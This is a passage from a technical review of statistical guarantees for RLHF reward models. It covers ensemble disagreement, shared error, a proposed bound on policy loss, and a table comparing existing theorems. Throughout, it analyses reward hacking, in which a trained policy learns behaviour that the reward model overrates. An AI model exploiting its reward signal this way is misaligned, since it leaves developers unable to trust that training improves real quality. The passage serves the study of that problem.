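The T5 experiments directly support the finding that disagreement grows, but it need not grow in step with the error, as Zhang and colleagues' ensemble showed on the TL;DR summaries. Selecting from a fixed set of candidates would produce growing disagreement only if the uncertain answers also had larger errors in their average score.

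When the members of an ensemble are wrong but agree, saying that they share an error nearly restates the observation. A fuller theory would predict which errors they will share. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* offers a possible starting point. It traces preferences that reverse under harmless rewording to brittle features that predict the labels in training. A classifier could recognise the reworded inputs after a sparse autoencoder had re-expressed the hidden states as a larger set of mostly inactive features, but in the raw hidden states the reworded inputs were nearly indistinguishable from the originals. An uncertainty estimate computed from the raw states might therefore be as low for such an answer as for a familiar one. The same might be true of every head in an ensemble that shares those states.

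### The form of a satisfactory theorem

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats reward hacking as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model. It raises the question of what a good fit to the preference data guarantees once the reward becomes a target for optimisation. A useful answer would have to cover learned features and policies that move away from the data, account explicitly for shared error, and limit how much worse the final policy is than it could have been. An accurate interval around each score is not enough for that.

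Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, measured relative to the reference policy so that offsets cancel, and let Ĵ(π) be the reward model's estimate of it. The theorem would establish that, with high probability and for every policy that training could reach,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ U(π) + B(π).

U is the part of the error that more comparisons would remove, and developers should be able to compute it from the data and the trained network. B is the shared part, which no number of similar comparisons reduces. Suppose that developers choose the policy π̂ that maximises Ĵ − U. For any target policy π*, the argument behind Zhu and colleagues' theorem then gives

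J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2U(π*) + B(π*) + B(π̂).

The penalty accounts for U(π̂), so U matters only for the target policy. But the last term, B(π̂), remains. This is the shared error of the policy that training produces, and optimisation tends to make it large. If U(π*) is 0.1 and B(π*) is 0.05, but π̂ has learned behaviour that the reward model overrates by 1, the loss is guaranteed only to be at most 1.25. If outside labels provided an upper limit on B for every policy, developers could subtract that limit as well. With a limit of 0.1 for the target policy, the loss would be at most 0.4, whatever the other policies had learned to exploit.

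Existing theorems each supply some of this:

| Result | Learned features | Policies that leave the data | Shared error | Subject of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic policy | No | Yes | No | Loss of the final policy |
| Huang and colleagues' χ² penalty | Any reward model | Yes | Yes, inside an error level that developers must know | Loss of the final policy |
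| Two-anchor certificate of Afrin and Shihab | Any reward model | No | Yes, measured with outside anchors | Quality lost by selection |
| UARM's intervals | Any model of the ratings | No | Only errors that the ratings reveal | Interval around a rating |
| Joint predictions of Wen and colleagues | Any predictor | No | No | Loss relative to the exact posterior |

UARM's basic guarantee requires the calibration data and the new answers to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A policy that has changed during training breaks this condition. According to the paper's limitations section, severe distribution shift could make the intervals unreliable.

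Theorems about online learning allow the policy to change and collect new labels during training, but they simplify the reward model. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) assumes Bradley-Terry labels and a finite set of possible reward functions. A neural network technically satisfies the second assumption, because a computer stores each parameter with finite precision. Error bounds for a finite set typically scale with √(log N / n), where N is the number of functions and n the number of comparisons. One billion parameters of 16 bits each allow log N to be as large as 11 billion. With 62,000 comparisons, the square root is about 420, which makes the bound far too large to be useful. A theory of learned features would need to explain why the reward functions that training finds are so much less varied than this count allows. The wide-network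 theory does so only by assuming that the features barely change.

Huang and colleagues' theorem comes closest to the required form. It applies to any reward model and any cause of error, provided that developers know the error level ε, which they could estimate from outside anchors. If a wrong answer is worth 0 and a correct one 1, the error variance of 0.017 from Afrin and Shihab's GSM8K audit gives an ε of about 0.13. For a target policy with a coverage coefficient C of 16, the guarantee 2√C · ε is 1.04, which is more than the difference in value between a wrong answer and a correct one. This calculation uses the variance estimate without adding the much larger allowance for sampling error.

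The bound is so loose because ε is the average error over all answers, so the theorem has to cover a policy that favours the answers with the largest errors. An uncertainty estimate for each answer could tighten the bound, but only if someone proved that the estimate is an upper limit on that answer's error, including the part that the models share.
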